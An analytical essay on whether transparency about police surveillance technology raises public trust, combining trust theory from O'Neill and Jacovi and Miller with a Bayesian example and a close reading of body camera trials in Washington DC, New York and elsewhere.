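# Does Transparency About Surveillance Technology Raise Public Trust in Its Operators?

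## Trust, trustworthiness and what transparency is expected to do

Police forces and city governments use a growing number of systems to watch public places, including cameras on officers' uniforms, roadside license plate readers, and software that matches faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Residents seldom get to choose or refuse such a system, and they cannot tell from the street what its operator, the body that runs it and answers for its use, does with the records. Operators have commonly responded to the resulting suspicion by promising transparency, meaning that they make information about a system available to outsiders, and community input, meaning a formal way for residents to comment on a system, advise on it or decide its use. AI developers make similar promises about their models. All of these promises rest on the claim that openness increases trust.

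The President's Task Force on 21st Century Policing, set up by Barack Obama in December 2014, told US police agencies to establish "a culture of transparency and accountability to build public trust and legitimacy", in the words of an executive summary on the American Bar Foundation's website (2023). The British Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) argues for new rules on police facial recognition on the related ground that the present law is too complicated to give the public consistent confidence that the technology is used responsibly. Critics of the technology often accept the link between transparency and trust too. When the government committed to a dedicated legal framework, the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) replied that the framework would have to protect fundamental rights to earn public trust, and that safeguards,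 oversight and transparency should have been in place before the cameras.

*Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance* (Viola and Laidler, 2022) disputes the belief that transparency restores trust, which its editors describe as dominant among scholars and in public debate. Its contributors argue that under some conditions transparency becomes a tool of social control that erodes trust, and that mistrust sometimes protects people's rights better than trust does.

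### Trust and trustworthiness

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "trust", which people use both for an attitude and for the quality that would justify it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished the two in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that people place trust in others without a guarantee, and have no need of it where they have proof. Trustworthiness is a quality of the other party and does not depend on what anyone believes. People can therefore trust those who don't deserve it and distrust those who do. O'Neill's examples, in the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, were the investors who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused a sound measles vaccine for their children.

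For a surveillance system, trust is a resident's willingness to rely on the operator, and trustworthiness is how far the operator behaves as it should. Researchers usually measure trust by survey. O'Neill doubted this method because people tell pollsters that they distrust the police and then call the police when trouble threatens. She preferred evidence from conduct, since someone who really mistrusts tap water buys bottled water. But she conceded that conduct reveals little where people cannot opt out, and this applies to cameras on public streets. Most of the available evidence still comes from surveys, despite their weaknesses.

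*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trusting a system as believing that it will keep to some "contract" and accepting being vulnerable if it does not. The contract is whatever behavior the person counts on, and Jacovi and Miller insist that any discussion of trust should name it. With surveillance, for example, a resident may trust the police to delete plate records after thirty days but not to keep those records from other agencies. A single survey question about "trust in the police" does not separate the two.

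Jacovi and Miller then ask what causes the trust. They call it *warranted* when trustworthiness causes it and *unwarranted* when something else does. To tell which it is, they imagine making the system worse at keeping its contract and ask whether trust would fall. For example, a well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and good predictions, so the two tend to occur together. But if the interface wins the user over, the predictions could deteriorate without changing the user's trust. They add that a trustworthy system can attract unwarranted trust, in which case the user has been lucky and has no protection if the system gets worse.

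Distrust is likewise warranted when it follows from a real failure to keep the contract, and Jacovi and Miller think a responsible developer should want users to have warranted distrust. By the same standard, if a city publishes accurate records of surveillance misuse and trust drops as a result, the disclosure has succeeded.

Legitimacy, the other half of the task force's phrase, is the belief that an authority has the right to exercise its power and ought to be obeyed. A person can think a police force legitimate and still not trust it with a database. According to the executive summary on the American Bar Foundation's site, the public confers legitimacy only on those whom it *believes* to act in procedurally just ways. Procedural justice means fair treatment in the course of a decision, whatever the decision turns out to be, and researchers usually divide it into four elements:

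- **Voice:** people can give their side before the authority decides.
- **Neutrality:** the authority applies its rules consistently and explains them.
- **Respect:** it treats people with dignity.
- **Trustworthy motives:** it shows that it cares about the interests of those it deals with.

Community input is meant to give people a voice on the scale of a city, and publishing the rules is meant to provide neutrality. The summary's sentence is about what people believe, so it leaves open whether they are right. Critics object that a courteous procedure can pacify people who have good reason to complain.

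### What an operator can disclose

"Transparency" can mean disclosing several different things: that a surveillance system exists, the rules that govern it, records of its use, or its results. In September 2026, for example, Milwaukee police opened a public web page about their Flock Safety license plate readers. According to the department's *MPD Launches Flock ALPR Transparency Portal*, the page gives the number of cameras, which tells residents that the system exists and how large it is. It also covers the rules, summarizing policy and giving the settings for keeping and sharing data. Finally, it gives some records of use, including how many searches officers made in the past thirty days, what types of offense they were investigating, and how often the cameras read a plate on a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles.

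Outsiders cannot tell from a count of searches whether any particular search was proper. They would need the audit log, which records who searched, when and for what stated reason, and even the log contains only the reason the officer chose to enter. The department's announcement also omits results such as arrests, mistaken stops or findings of misuse. A few days earlier, the ACLU of Wisconsin (2026), a civil liberties group, had welcomed the city's new rules for the readers and credited them to more than a year of pressure from residents. But it rejected an arrangement in which police are "responsible for policing themselves", and asked for independent oversight and a warrant requirement.

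Operators like to choose for themselves what to disclose, especially about results. The Home Office reports that London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 as a direct result of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. That figure is useful, but to judge the system a reader would also need to know the number of false matches, the number of faces scanned and how many of the arrests officers would have made anyway.

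An operator can publish its rules without helping people understand them. According to the Home Office, a resident of Croydon in south London who wanted to understand the basis for live facial recognition on the local high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local police force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments. These documents are all public, but hardly anyone will read them.

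### Three routes from disclosure to trust

Disclosure might raise trust by improving the operator's conduct, by informing people about that conduct, or by signaling good will.

Transparency can raise trust by giving operators a reason to behave better. An officer who expects someone else to read the search log has a reason not to look up a former partner's car. O'Neill's 2009 lecture gives this as one of the two main ways in which accountability works: it identifies untrustworthy action and penalizes it. This requires someone to read the record and have the power to penalize misuse. Trust will then rise only if residents notice the better conduct, either in their own dealings with officers or through evidence that reaches them. But O'Neill also warned, in the Reith Lectures, that people who know their words will become public may shade the truth, and that candid reports can give way to bland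 ones.

The other route O'Neill identifies is information. Accountability gives non-experts evidence for placing or refusing trust, so trust can rise or fall depending on what the evidence shows. She argued that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and check it in some way, while large amounts of material they cannot check leave them with "cynicism and half-belief". In her medical example, accountability rules require doctors who are probably trustworthy to give patients consent forms too complex to follow, and these doctors may end up less trusted than if they had given a short, honest account.

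The goodwill route needs no evidence about conduct. An operator holds a public meeting or opens a web page, and residents think better of it for having made the gesture. This trust resembles trust in the program with the handsome interface, because it would survive a decline in the operator's conduct. Only improved conduct and accurate information can warrant trust. However, a gesture can itself be informative if an untrustworthy operator would find it too damaging to make. Handing a complete audit log to a hostile newspaper would meet that condition, though putting up a page of policy summaries usually would not.

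O'Neill also argued, more broadly, that trust seemed to recede in the same years that transparency advanced, but this historical argument is weaker than it first appears. The evidence for declining trust came from polls, and she had argued in the same lectures that polls show little about where people actually place their trust. A decline could also mean that openness exposed real misconduct, in which case the new distrust was warranted. In 2009 she granted that malpractice explains some of the decline. She is more convincing on the narrower point that publication does little for trust unless people can assess what the operator publishes.

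Perhaps, then, residents should not have to do the assessing. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, trace public distrust of AI to the lack of a developed regulatory system that would guarantee that the AI around us is trustworthy. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles says that members of the public cannot determine whether an individual AI system is trustworthy, and that it is not their job to do so. They need to know that somebody competent examines these systems and has the authority to impose sanctions. Jacovi and Miller allow for this as trust "by proxy", in which an expert's evaluation gives non-experts grounds for trust. The public must then decide whether to trust the examiner, an old difficulty that O'Neill also raised.

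### Why an audit can tell people more than a policy

How much a disclosure should change a reasonable person's trust in an operator depends on how much more often good operators make such disclosures than bad ones. Suppose 200 police forces use plate readers, and officers reliably follow the rules in 100 of them but not in the other 100. A resident who knows nothing else about the local force would put the chance that it is reliable at 50%.

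Suppose that 100 forces are reliable and 100 are not. Suppose also that 90% of the reliable forces publish a policy, and that 80% of the unreliable ones do too, because a policy is easy to write. Of the 170 forces with a published policy, 90 are reliable, so when a resident learns that the local force has published one, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to 53%. Now suppose that an outside auditor examines the search logs, and that 90% of reliable forces pass but only 30% of unreliable ones do. Of the 120 that pass, 90 are reliable, so a pass raises the chance from 50% to 75%.

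| What the resident learns | Reliable forces (of 100) | Unreliable forces (of 100) | Chance that the force is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a policy | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| It publishes no policy | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| It passes the audit | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| It fails the audit | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |

The table uses Bayes' theorem. After the news, the odds that a force is reliable equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two middle columns. That ratio is 90 to 80, or slightly more than one, for a published policy, and three for a passed audit. Not publishing a policy lowers the estimated probability that a force is reliable much more than publishing one raises it, so a force may publish mainly to avoid looking worse than its neighbors.

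The audit rows all depend on the assumption that 30% of unreliable forces pass. If forces choose and pay their own auditors, and 80% of the unreliable ones pass, then passing is exactly as good evidence of reliability as having a policy. Jacovi and Miller set a very demanding ideal, in which an evaluation is trustworthy if a system can pass it only when the system is capable of keeping its contract.

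The example also bears on the claim that openness earns trust, because the audit moves trust from forces that do not deserve it toward forces that do, without raising the average. If residents update as the table describes, 120 forces end at 75% and 80 end at 12.5%, and the average is still 50%. Honest evidence raises the average only if residents were too pessimistic to begin with. If 160 of the 200 forces were reliable while residents still assumed even odds, the audits would lift average trust to about 61%. Better conduct can also justify a rise. If the prospect of an audit leads 20 of the unreliable forces to reform, a resident who knows this can start from 60%, and a pass then raises the figure to 82%. A general rise in trust that comes from neither a correction of undue pessimism nor better conduct is probably the result of good will.

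### How to read the trials

Randomized trials are the clearest way to find out whether a camera or a disclosure has an effect. Researchers randomly assign officers, police stops or survey respondents to receive the measure or go without it. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so any later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the measure. Researchers sometimes assign whole precincts, because residents experience the policing of an area rather than of a single officer. This reduces statistical precision, because people in one precinct share the same officers and local news and so tend to give similar answers. If researchers interview 100 people in each of 40 precincts, and 2% of the variation in answers lies between precincts, the 4,000 interviews carry about as much information as 1,340 independent ones. Assigning individual officers avoids this loss but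 risks contamination, in which the measure also affects the comparison group. For example, when an officer without a camera answers a call beside a colleague who has one, both behave as if they are being filmed. Contamination usually shrinks the measured effect, so a finding of "no difference" may partly reflect the comparison group's exposure to cameras.

Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often compare them using a standardized effect size called Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If trust on a five-point scale averages 3.0 in one group and 3.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, then *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A *d* of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who received the measure score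 above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the measure had no effect. A large trial can detect much smaller effects that would not matter to a police chief, while a small trial can miss effects that would.

A trial that ends with a survey measures trust but cannot, by itself, show whether that trust is warranted. Jacovi and Miller describe a way to test this, which is to measure trust, change the system's actual trustworthiness, and measure trust again. Almost no police force would agree to behave worse in half its precincts for an experiment, so researchers vary the disclosure instead. They then need separate evidence on conduct, such as complaints, uses of force or search logs, to judge whether trust has followed it. Survey experiments about fictional police departments are also limited because trust, on Jacovi and Miller's definition, involves accepting a risk, and respondents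 take no risk when they read about a fictional city.

Much of the trial evidence concerns body-worn cameras, which are unusual among surveillance technologies because they record their operators as well as the public. They capture what an officer says and much of what the officer does, and the officer knows it. Hopes that the cameras would win residents over, in New York City and elsewhere, drew on this recording of officers. Plate readers and facial recognition cameras collect images of the public but not of the people who later search them. A comparable check on those people would require an audit log that someone outside the force can read. Evidence that body cameras improve conduct would therefore not show that a plate reader with a published policy does too. Any failure of body cameras to raise trust may also be specific to them, since police departments usually hold the footage and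 most residents never see any of it.

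## Washington, DC: did body cameras change how police behave?

Most residents never see body camera footage, so cameras can justify more trust in the police mainly by improving how officers behave. The first question is therefore whether their behavior improved.

Body cameras might improve police conduct because people who know they are being watched tend to follow the rules, and because a recording makes violations more likely to come to light. Civilians are also being recorded and may calm down, so a fall in the use of force can reflect restraint by officers or civilians.

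### Rialto, California

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first randomized trial of body cameras, which took place in Rialto, a city of about 100,000 people. Farrar was Rialto's police chief, and the manufacturer Taser supplied the cameras. All 54 frontline officers took part for a year from February 2012. Each week the researchers randomly assigned shifts, rather than officers, to have cameras or not, which produced 489 shifts with cameras and 499 without. On camera shifts, officers had to record every encounter with the public, apart from a few kinds such as dealings with informants, and they told people that they were filming.

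During the year-long trial, the department recorded 25 incidents of force, 17 on shifts without cameras and 8 on shifts with them. Complaints against officers fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. By these numbers, cameras roughly halved the use of force and nearly eliminated complaints.

But 25 incidents are very few. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) for the ratio between the two rates of force runs from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference. Counting incidents per 1,000 contacts with the public gave a statistically significant but small effect (*d* = 0.14). The evidence on complaints is weaker still. Of the three complaints, two arose on shifts with cameras and one on a shift without, so complaints had fallen on both kinds of shift, and comparing the two cannot show why.

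Officers also used force less often on the shifts without cameras. Those 499 shifts had 17 incidents, equivalent to about 34 over a full year's shifts, whereas the department had recorded between 65 and 70 incidents in each of the three previous years. Ariel and colleagues had warned that the cameras might also affect how officers behaved on shifts without them, since the same officers worked both. That would explain the drop, but so would anything else that changed in 2012 in a small department whose chief was running an experiment on conduct.

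### The Washington trial

Washington's trial had about forty times as many officers. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) ran it with the city's Metropolitan Police Department and reported the results in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. Yokum and Ravishankar worked for The Lab @ DC, a research team inside the city government, and Ravishankar also worked in the police chief's office. They found no good news about the expensive program, although insiders might be expected to find some.

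The trial covered 2,224 officers ranked sergeant or below who worked on patrol or in stations. Within each police district, the researchers grouped officers with similar backgrounds and randomly chose who in each group would get a camera. In total, 1,189 officers received cameras and 1,035 did not. Two districts got their cameras in June 2015 and the other five between March and May 2016. The comparison ended in December 2016, when the department began giving cameras to everyone else. For each district, the researchers counted events over the first 212 days and converted them to yearly rates. They published their analysis plan before seeing any results, and two teams did the calculations independently.

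Officers mostly followed their assignment. Those with cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those without, according to *Errata*, a later note making small corrections to the paper.

The researchers measured four kinds of outcome from official records:

- **Force:** the incidents that officers themselves reported, as department policy required.
- **Complaints:** those that civilians filed with the department or with the city's independent Office of Police Complaints.
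- **Police activity:** tickets, arrests on particular charges, reports from calls, and injuries to officers.
- **Court results:** whether prosecutors pursued the original charges, and how those cases ended.

Cameras made no statistically significant difference to reported use of force, complaints or arrests for disorderly conduct. The main analysis used the 1,922 officers in the seven patrol districts. According to the team's working paper, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), officers without cameras reported 807 force incidents per 1,000 officers per year, and officers with cameras reported an estimated 74 more. The confidence interval runs from about 95 fewer to about 250 more, or from a 12% fall to a 30% rise. There were 280 complaints per 1,000 officers without cameras and an estimated 57 more for officers with them. Arrests for disorderly conduct, a charge that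 leaves officers much discretion, were an estimated 128 lower with cameras, on a base of 1,417.

Yokum and colleagues call these effects "very small". That understates the estimate for complaints, a rise of 57 on a base of 280, or a fifth, with an interval running from a slight fall to a rise of almost half. The trial is much more informative about force. It rules out anything like the halving in Rialto, but not a fall of a tenth, which would mean some 80 fewer uses of force a year for every 1,000 officers.

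### Why Washington saw no change

The simplest explanation is that cameras do not affect how officers act. An officer in a struggle may not think about the camera, and one who has worn it for months may stop noticing it. Yokum and colleagues discuss this possibility first, then consider why their study might have missed a real effect.

The cameras may have had no significant effect in Washington because earlier reforms had left less misconduct to prevent. A federal investigation in the late 1990s found a pattern of excessive force in the department. The city then agreed to reforms under federal oversight that lasted until 2008, and a later audit found the reforms still in place. Cameras might do more in a department where misconduct is more common. However, Washington's seven districts differed widely in how often officers used force, and the trial found no significant effect in any of them.

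Contamination is a more serious objection. About a third of calls drew only officers without cameras, a third drew only officers with them, and the rest drew both. So a colleague was wearing a camera on roughly half the calls attended by an officer without one. If a camera cut force by 60% on any call where one was present, officers with cameras would use force at 40% of the usual rate, and officers without them at about 70%, because half of their calls would be on film. The trial would then have shown a gap of 43%, but the data are consistent with a fall of 12% at most. By the same arithmetic, the trial could have missed a true reduction of about a fifth, but not a much larger one.

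Cameras could also have changed habits across the whole department, including among officers who never wore one. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) named this kind of spread in *Contagious Accountability*, a study of complaints at several police forces. If this had happened in Washington, force and complaints should have dropped in both groups once the cameras arrived. Yokum and colleagues looked for a drop and saw none. This check is fairly loose because it relies mostly on reading charts. *Errata* points out that the archived materials contain no statistical test behind the captions of the charts that show each district separately.

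Washington's officers were also used to being filmed before the trial began. Residents often record the police on their phones, and security cameras cover much of the city, so body cameras may have added little. To test this, the researchers looked at force used at night, when fewer other cameras capture what happens, and again found no effect. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

Officers wrote the force reports themselves, and an officer who knows that a takedown is on video may report it when he otherwise wouldn't have. Recorded force could therefore hold steady while actual force fell. Yokum and colleagues thought a large hidden fall was implausible, because the increase in reporting would have had to offset the drop in force almost exactly to produce such small recorded changes. Their doubt is reasonable, but official records can't show whether they were right.

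### Las Vegas and the combined evidence

A trial of more than 400 officers in Las Vegas had different results. *The Effects of Body-Worn Cameras on Police Activity and Police-Citizen Encounters* (2018) reports that officers with cameras generated fewer complaints and force reports than those without, but also made more arrests and issued more citations. Perhaps officers felt less free to let a minor offense go when a supervisor might watch the video. A resident who gets a ticket instead of a warning may not see that as better policing, even if the officer is polite.

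When sound trials disagree, researchers can pool their results. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs, pooled 116 separate effects from 30 studies, most of them American, that compared officers with and without cameras. The table gives its estimates for the main outcomes.

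| Outcome | Estimated change with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' use of force | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers start themselves | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |
| Assaults on officers and resistance | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |

Only the interval for complaints excludes zero, and only narrowly. Results also varied widely from place to place. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating crime programs, uses this review to rate body cameras "Ineffective" at changing force, arrests and several other outcomes. It separately rates one Australian camera program "Negative Effects" for both force and complaints.

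The fall in complaints does not prove that police behaved better. Officers may have been more polite, but some people may also have kept quiet, either because the video would refute a false complaint or because they expected the department to read the video in the officer's favor. Lum and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They note that officers tend to like cameras as protection against frivolous complaints. Cameras can also increase paperwork. In New York, officers with cameras drew fewer complaints but filed more reports of stops.

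### What newer studies add

Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of reforms meant to reduce force and complaints. Ten of the studies concerned cameras. Force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower among officers subject to a reform, but neither difference was significant. The average combines cameras with training, hiring standards and federal oversight, so it cannot replace the Campbell estimate for cameras alone. The British College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021), an evidence summary updated in October 2026, still relies on the Campbell review for force and complaints. It now also draws on a 2023 review of court outcomes, which found no significant overall effect on charges, convictions or guilty pleas.

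The strongest challenge comes from a three-month trial in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina in 2018, reported by Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring Technology*. They assigned 150 officers to wear cameras and 295 not to, so that about half of all dispatches would have no camera. They compared dispatches rather than officers, and counted a dispatch as treated if any officer there had a camera. Police were 61% less likely to use force on dispatches with a camera. Officers also filed fewer incomplete reports, and their reports of domestic violence rose by 69%.

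Barbosa and colleagues argue that so many earlier trials found little probably because most compared officers or shifts. Such comparisons do understate the effect of a camera that influences everyone present, but the arithmetic for Washington shows that an effect as large as the one they found would still have been visible there. Differences between the places probably explain more of the gap. Santa Catarina's homicide rate is about twice that of the United States, and within the trial cameras had the largest effect in areas where police had used the most force. Brazilian supervisors also reviewed the videos, and officers had reason to expect it. A different trial in Rio de Janeiro produced very little footage because officers there seldom followed the rules on recording.

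*Behind the yellow sticker* (2025) reports a randomized trial that compared cameras with and without bright warning stickers. The stickers increased how often officers used force, especially in encounters that officers had started themselves. This counts against the theory that people behave better once they notice the camera, although the study doesn't show whether an explanation from the officer would have prevented the increase.

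FWD.us, an American advocacy group, points out that police killed 1,314 people nationwide in 2025, up from 1,028 in 2014, before most large departments had cameras. Too much else changed over those years for the comparison to isolate the effect of cameras, but the totals do not show the large reduction that many supporters hoped for.

### Who controls the recording

Body cameras provide transparency only if the police turn them on and someone releases the footage to the public.

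Some departments use cameras that record for the whole shift, while others let officers turn them on by hand. During the trial, Washington required officers to start recording as soon as a dispatcher sent them to a call, or at the beginning of any police action they took on their own initiative. From September 2016 they also had to tell the dispatcher that the camera was on. The researchers estimated that even on the few days when there were fewer videos than expected, officers complied about 96% of the time. Strict rules may matter, since the review by Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where officers have less discretion over them. But the departments compared also differ in other ways, and Washington saw no reduction despite its strict rules.

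Departments also review only a small fraction of their footage, usually when there is a complaint, an injury or a prosecution. An officer in the Washington trial who uploaded 663 videos a year, at a little over 11 minutes each, produced more than 120 hours of video. Watching all the video from a thousand such officers would take about 60 full-time staff. An officer who knows how little is reviewed has less to fear from the camera than the theory assumes.

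In 2020, after the trial had ended, the District of Columbia's council passed emergency legislation requiring the mayor to publish body camera recordings and the officers' names within five business days of a death or serious use of force, unless the injured person or the next of kin objected. Department policy counts shootings, police dog bites, neck restraints and blows to the head with a weapon as serious force. The mayor does not have to publish recordings of rude traffic stops or improper searches, which are far more common. In Brazil, Barbosa and colleagues found that strict controls kept all but a small minority of recordings from the public. They describe the cameras as a way for the police to monitor themselves, which does not necessarily add outside scrutiny.

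Software may ease the shortage of reviewers. In an Arnold Ventures interview, *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, the criminologist Michael White describes programs that analyze the language in recordings, flag incidents for a supervisor and track each officer's behavior over time. They can identify good conduct as well as bad. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomized trials of this kind of review in two large American agencies. In one, under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), officers had significantly fewer encounters that the study classed as unprofessional. In the other, which had no outside overseer, the number of highly professional encounters rose. These results are more encouraging than those of most trials of cameras alone, and they suggest that being reviewed affects officers more than being recorded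 does. But courtesy is easier to change than the use of force, and the evidence is still early.

Police in Aurora, Colorado, used such software to review every minute of their officers' footage. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months. The department had stopped using the software months before those results came out, and the figure became public when the newspaper obtained the outside researchers' summary.

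## New York City: did body cameras change what residents thought of the police?

The Washington researchers used official records, which don't cover residents' opinions of the police. In New York, a federal judge had cited public distrust of the police as one reason to try cameras, and a research team interviewed about 12,000 residents to find out whether the cameras reduced it.

### A court order and high hopes

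In the 2000s New York police officers stopped, questioned and frisked very large numbers of people, with marked racial disparities. *Do body-worn cameras improve community perceptions of the police?* (Braga, MacDonald and Barao 2021) cites an estimate that officers stopped 80% of the city's Black 16- and 17-year-olds at least once in 2006 alone. In 2013 the federal judge Shira Scheindlin found the police department liable for a pattern of unconstitutional stops in *Floyd v. City of New York*. The remedies included new policies on stops and discipline, an independent monitor, and a trial of body cameras, which the criminologists Braga, MacDonald and Barao later ran. Scheindlin wanted to know whether cameras would produce objective records of stops, encourage lawful and respectful encounters, help settle accusations of misconduct, and ease distrust between the police and the public.

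Before New York City launched its body camera program, the police department asked the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, to collect comments on its draft camera policy. *Report to the NYPD Summarizing Public Feedback* describes overwhelming support for cameras, and 82% of those who answered the project's 2016 survey hoped that cameras would improve relations between police and residents. Announcing the program in April 2017, Mayor Bill de Blasio said cameras would "bring police and communities closer together". Nationally, three-quarters of large police agencies cited improving community perceptions as a key reason for adopting cameras.

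Braga and colleagues point out that advocates of body cameras rarely explained how the cameras would improve relations between police and residents. The advocates talked about openness, accountability and civil encounters, and assumed that better relations would follow.

### How the trial worked

The researchers took the 40 precincts whose officers had drawn the most complaints and sorted them into 20 pairs with similar populations, crime and police activity. In each pair, a computer program picked one precinct at random to receive cameras. The trial covered 3,889 officers, 1,991 in the camera precincts and 1,898 in the others. All of them worked either the 3 p.m. to midnight shift or in plainclothes anti-crime units. Each camera precinct used the cameras for a year, starting between April and November 2017.

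Assigning whole precincts to one group or the other largely avoided the contamination that affected the Washington trial. Only 18 of New York's 3,889 officers switched groups during the year.

Before the trial, a polling firm interviewed 3,000 residents of the camera precincts and 3,000 residents of the comparison precincts by telephone. A year or more later, it interviewed 3,037 and 3,020 different residents, respectively. Between 26% and 29% of the people it tried to reach took part. The interviewers asked whether local officers respected people's rights, treated them fairly, abused their authority or frisked too many people. Residents who had been stopped by the police or had asked them for help in the previous twelve months also rated that encounter.

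To estimate the effect of the cameras, the researchers compared changes rather than levels:

*effect = (camera precincts after − camera precincts before) − (comparison precincts after − comparison precincts before)*

Suppose favorable opinion rose from 55% to 60% in the camera precincts and from 56% to 60% in the others. The estimated effect of the cameras would be one percentage point, because opinion rose four points without them. This difference-in-differences method keeps citywide changes, such as a police scandal or a fall in crime, from being mistaken for an effect of the cameras.

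The comparison between precincts also removes any goodwill that the cameras created across the whole city. Residents of the comparison precincts heard the mayor's announcement too, and from December 2017 the department was equipping officers in the 37 precincts outside the trial. If the announcement improved opinions of the police citywide, the trial could not have detected it. The trial tested whether people's opinions improved when the officers in their own neighborhood wore cameras.

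### No measurable change in opinion

Braga and colleagues found that the cameras had no significant effect on residents' general views of the police or on ratings of their own recent encounters. Before the trial, fewer than 60% of residents felt favorably toward the officers in their neighborhood, so opinion had plenty of room to improve.

The researchers made 26 comparisons and found two significant differences, when about one would be expected by chance at the usual threshold. Residents of the camera precincts expressed less distrust of local officers, and fewer of them said the police had stopped someone else in their household. Neither difference remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

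The trial's most favorable result for the cameras was an estimated fall in distrust of about 0.16 standard deviations, which would be small even if it were real. Positive feelings about local officers rose by only 0.06, and the margin of error excludes a rise of much more than 0.2. The fall in distrust appeared among white respondents and hardly at all among Black or Hispanic ones. That breakdown by race was exploratory, but it offers no sign that the cameras won over the communities whose treatment had led to the lawsuit.

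O'Neill preferred to judge trust by what people do, and one of the survey's questions came close to measuring that. Residents of the camera precincts were no more likely than others to have contacted the police for help. An earlier study in Denver, which did not assign cameras at random, found that calls to the police rose on quiet residential streets where officers wore cameras, but not on high-crime streets.

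The comparison between the two groups should hold despite the low response rates, because the rates were nearly the same in both. Face-to-face interviews in five of the 20 pairs also produced the same result. The general level of trust is less certain, since people who dislike the police may well hang up on a survey about them, which would inflate it.

### Fewer complaints and more stop reports

The cameras did affect officers' behavior. *Body-worn Cameras, Lawful Police Stops, and NYPD Officer Compliance* (Braga, MacDonald and McCabe, 2022) reports that complaints against officers with cameras fell by 21% relative to the comparison officers. Officers with cameras also filed almost 39% more stop reports, the forms they must complete whenever they stop someone. Arrests, arrests involving force and summonses did not change.

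The researchers argue that stop reports increased because officers were reporting stops they would previously have left unreported, not because they were stopping more people. More stops would be a poor result for a remedy against excessive stopping. *Twelfth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Zimroth, 2020), by the lawyer the court appointed to oversee the reforms, explains that an officer who knows a video of a stop exists also knows that a missing report is much easier to discover.

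The telephone survey provides a separate check on this explanation, because residents know whether an officer has stopped them even if the officer didn't record it. If officers with cameras had been stopping 39% more people, residents of those precincts should have reported more stops. They reported slightly fewer stops on foot than the comparison group, although the difference could be due to chance. The survey therefore favors the paperwork explanation.

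The monitor's team also read a sample of the reports and judged those from the camera precincts less likely to describe a lawful stop. This could happen without officers behaving worse if cameras led them to report more of their stops. Suppose that officers in each group make 100 stops, 30 of them unlawful. Without cameras, they file reports on 55 of the lawful stops and 5 of the unlawful ones, so 8% of their 60 reports describe an unlawful stop. With cameras, they file reports on 60 lawful stops and 23 unlawful ones. That is 83 reports, or 38% more, and 28% of them describe an unlawful stop, even though officers made the same number of unlawful stops in both groups.

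For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether stops became more lawful, because nobody could review the stops that officers without cameras failed to report. The fall in complaints is also ambiguous, as it was in other trials. The strongest finding on conduct is that officers with cameras kept more honest records.

Those records went first to supervisors and the monitor. Zimroth's report reached the court in November 2020, almost two years after the last telephone interview, so the residents surveyed could not have known that cameras were revealing unlawful stops. If they had known, some might reasonably have trusted the police less.

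Other outsiders also gained access to the footage. Gotham Gazette, a local news site, reported that the complaint board's requests for video rose from 410 in the second quarter of 2018 to 1,134 in the same quarter of 2019. A police spokesperson told the site that the cameras "help to cultivate trust" with New Yorkers. The trial had found no evidence that they did, but it had little influence on policy because the department had decided to equip more than 22,000 officers before the results came in.

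### Why better conduct might not raise trust

Even if the fall in complaints reflected a real improvement in how officers treated people, the public would hardly have noticed it. Officers in the trial drew about one complaint each for every four years of service, so a 21% reduction across 1,991 officers comes to roughly 110 fewer complaints a year. About 2.3 million people lived in the camera precincts, so this amounts to about one fewer complaint for every 21,000 residents, which is too small a change for a telephone survey to detect.

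Few residents had any dealings with the police. Before the trial, about 12% said that an officer had stopped their car in the neighborhood during the past year, 5% that an officer had stopped them on foot, and 20% that they had asked the police for help. Many encounters during the trial involved officers without cameras, because it left out most officers on the day and overnight shifts. Fewer than half of the roughly 4,600 officers in the camera precincts took part.

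Some residents who met an officer with a camera may not have noticed it. Department policy required officers to tell people they were recording as soon as reasonably practical. The researchers relied on this policy instead of asking respondents whether they had seen a camera, and they could not measure how often officers followed the rule.

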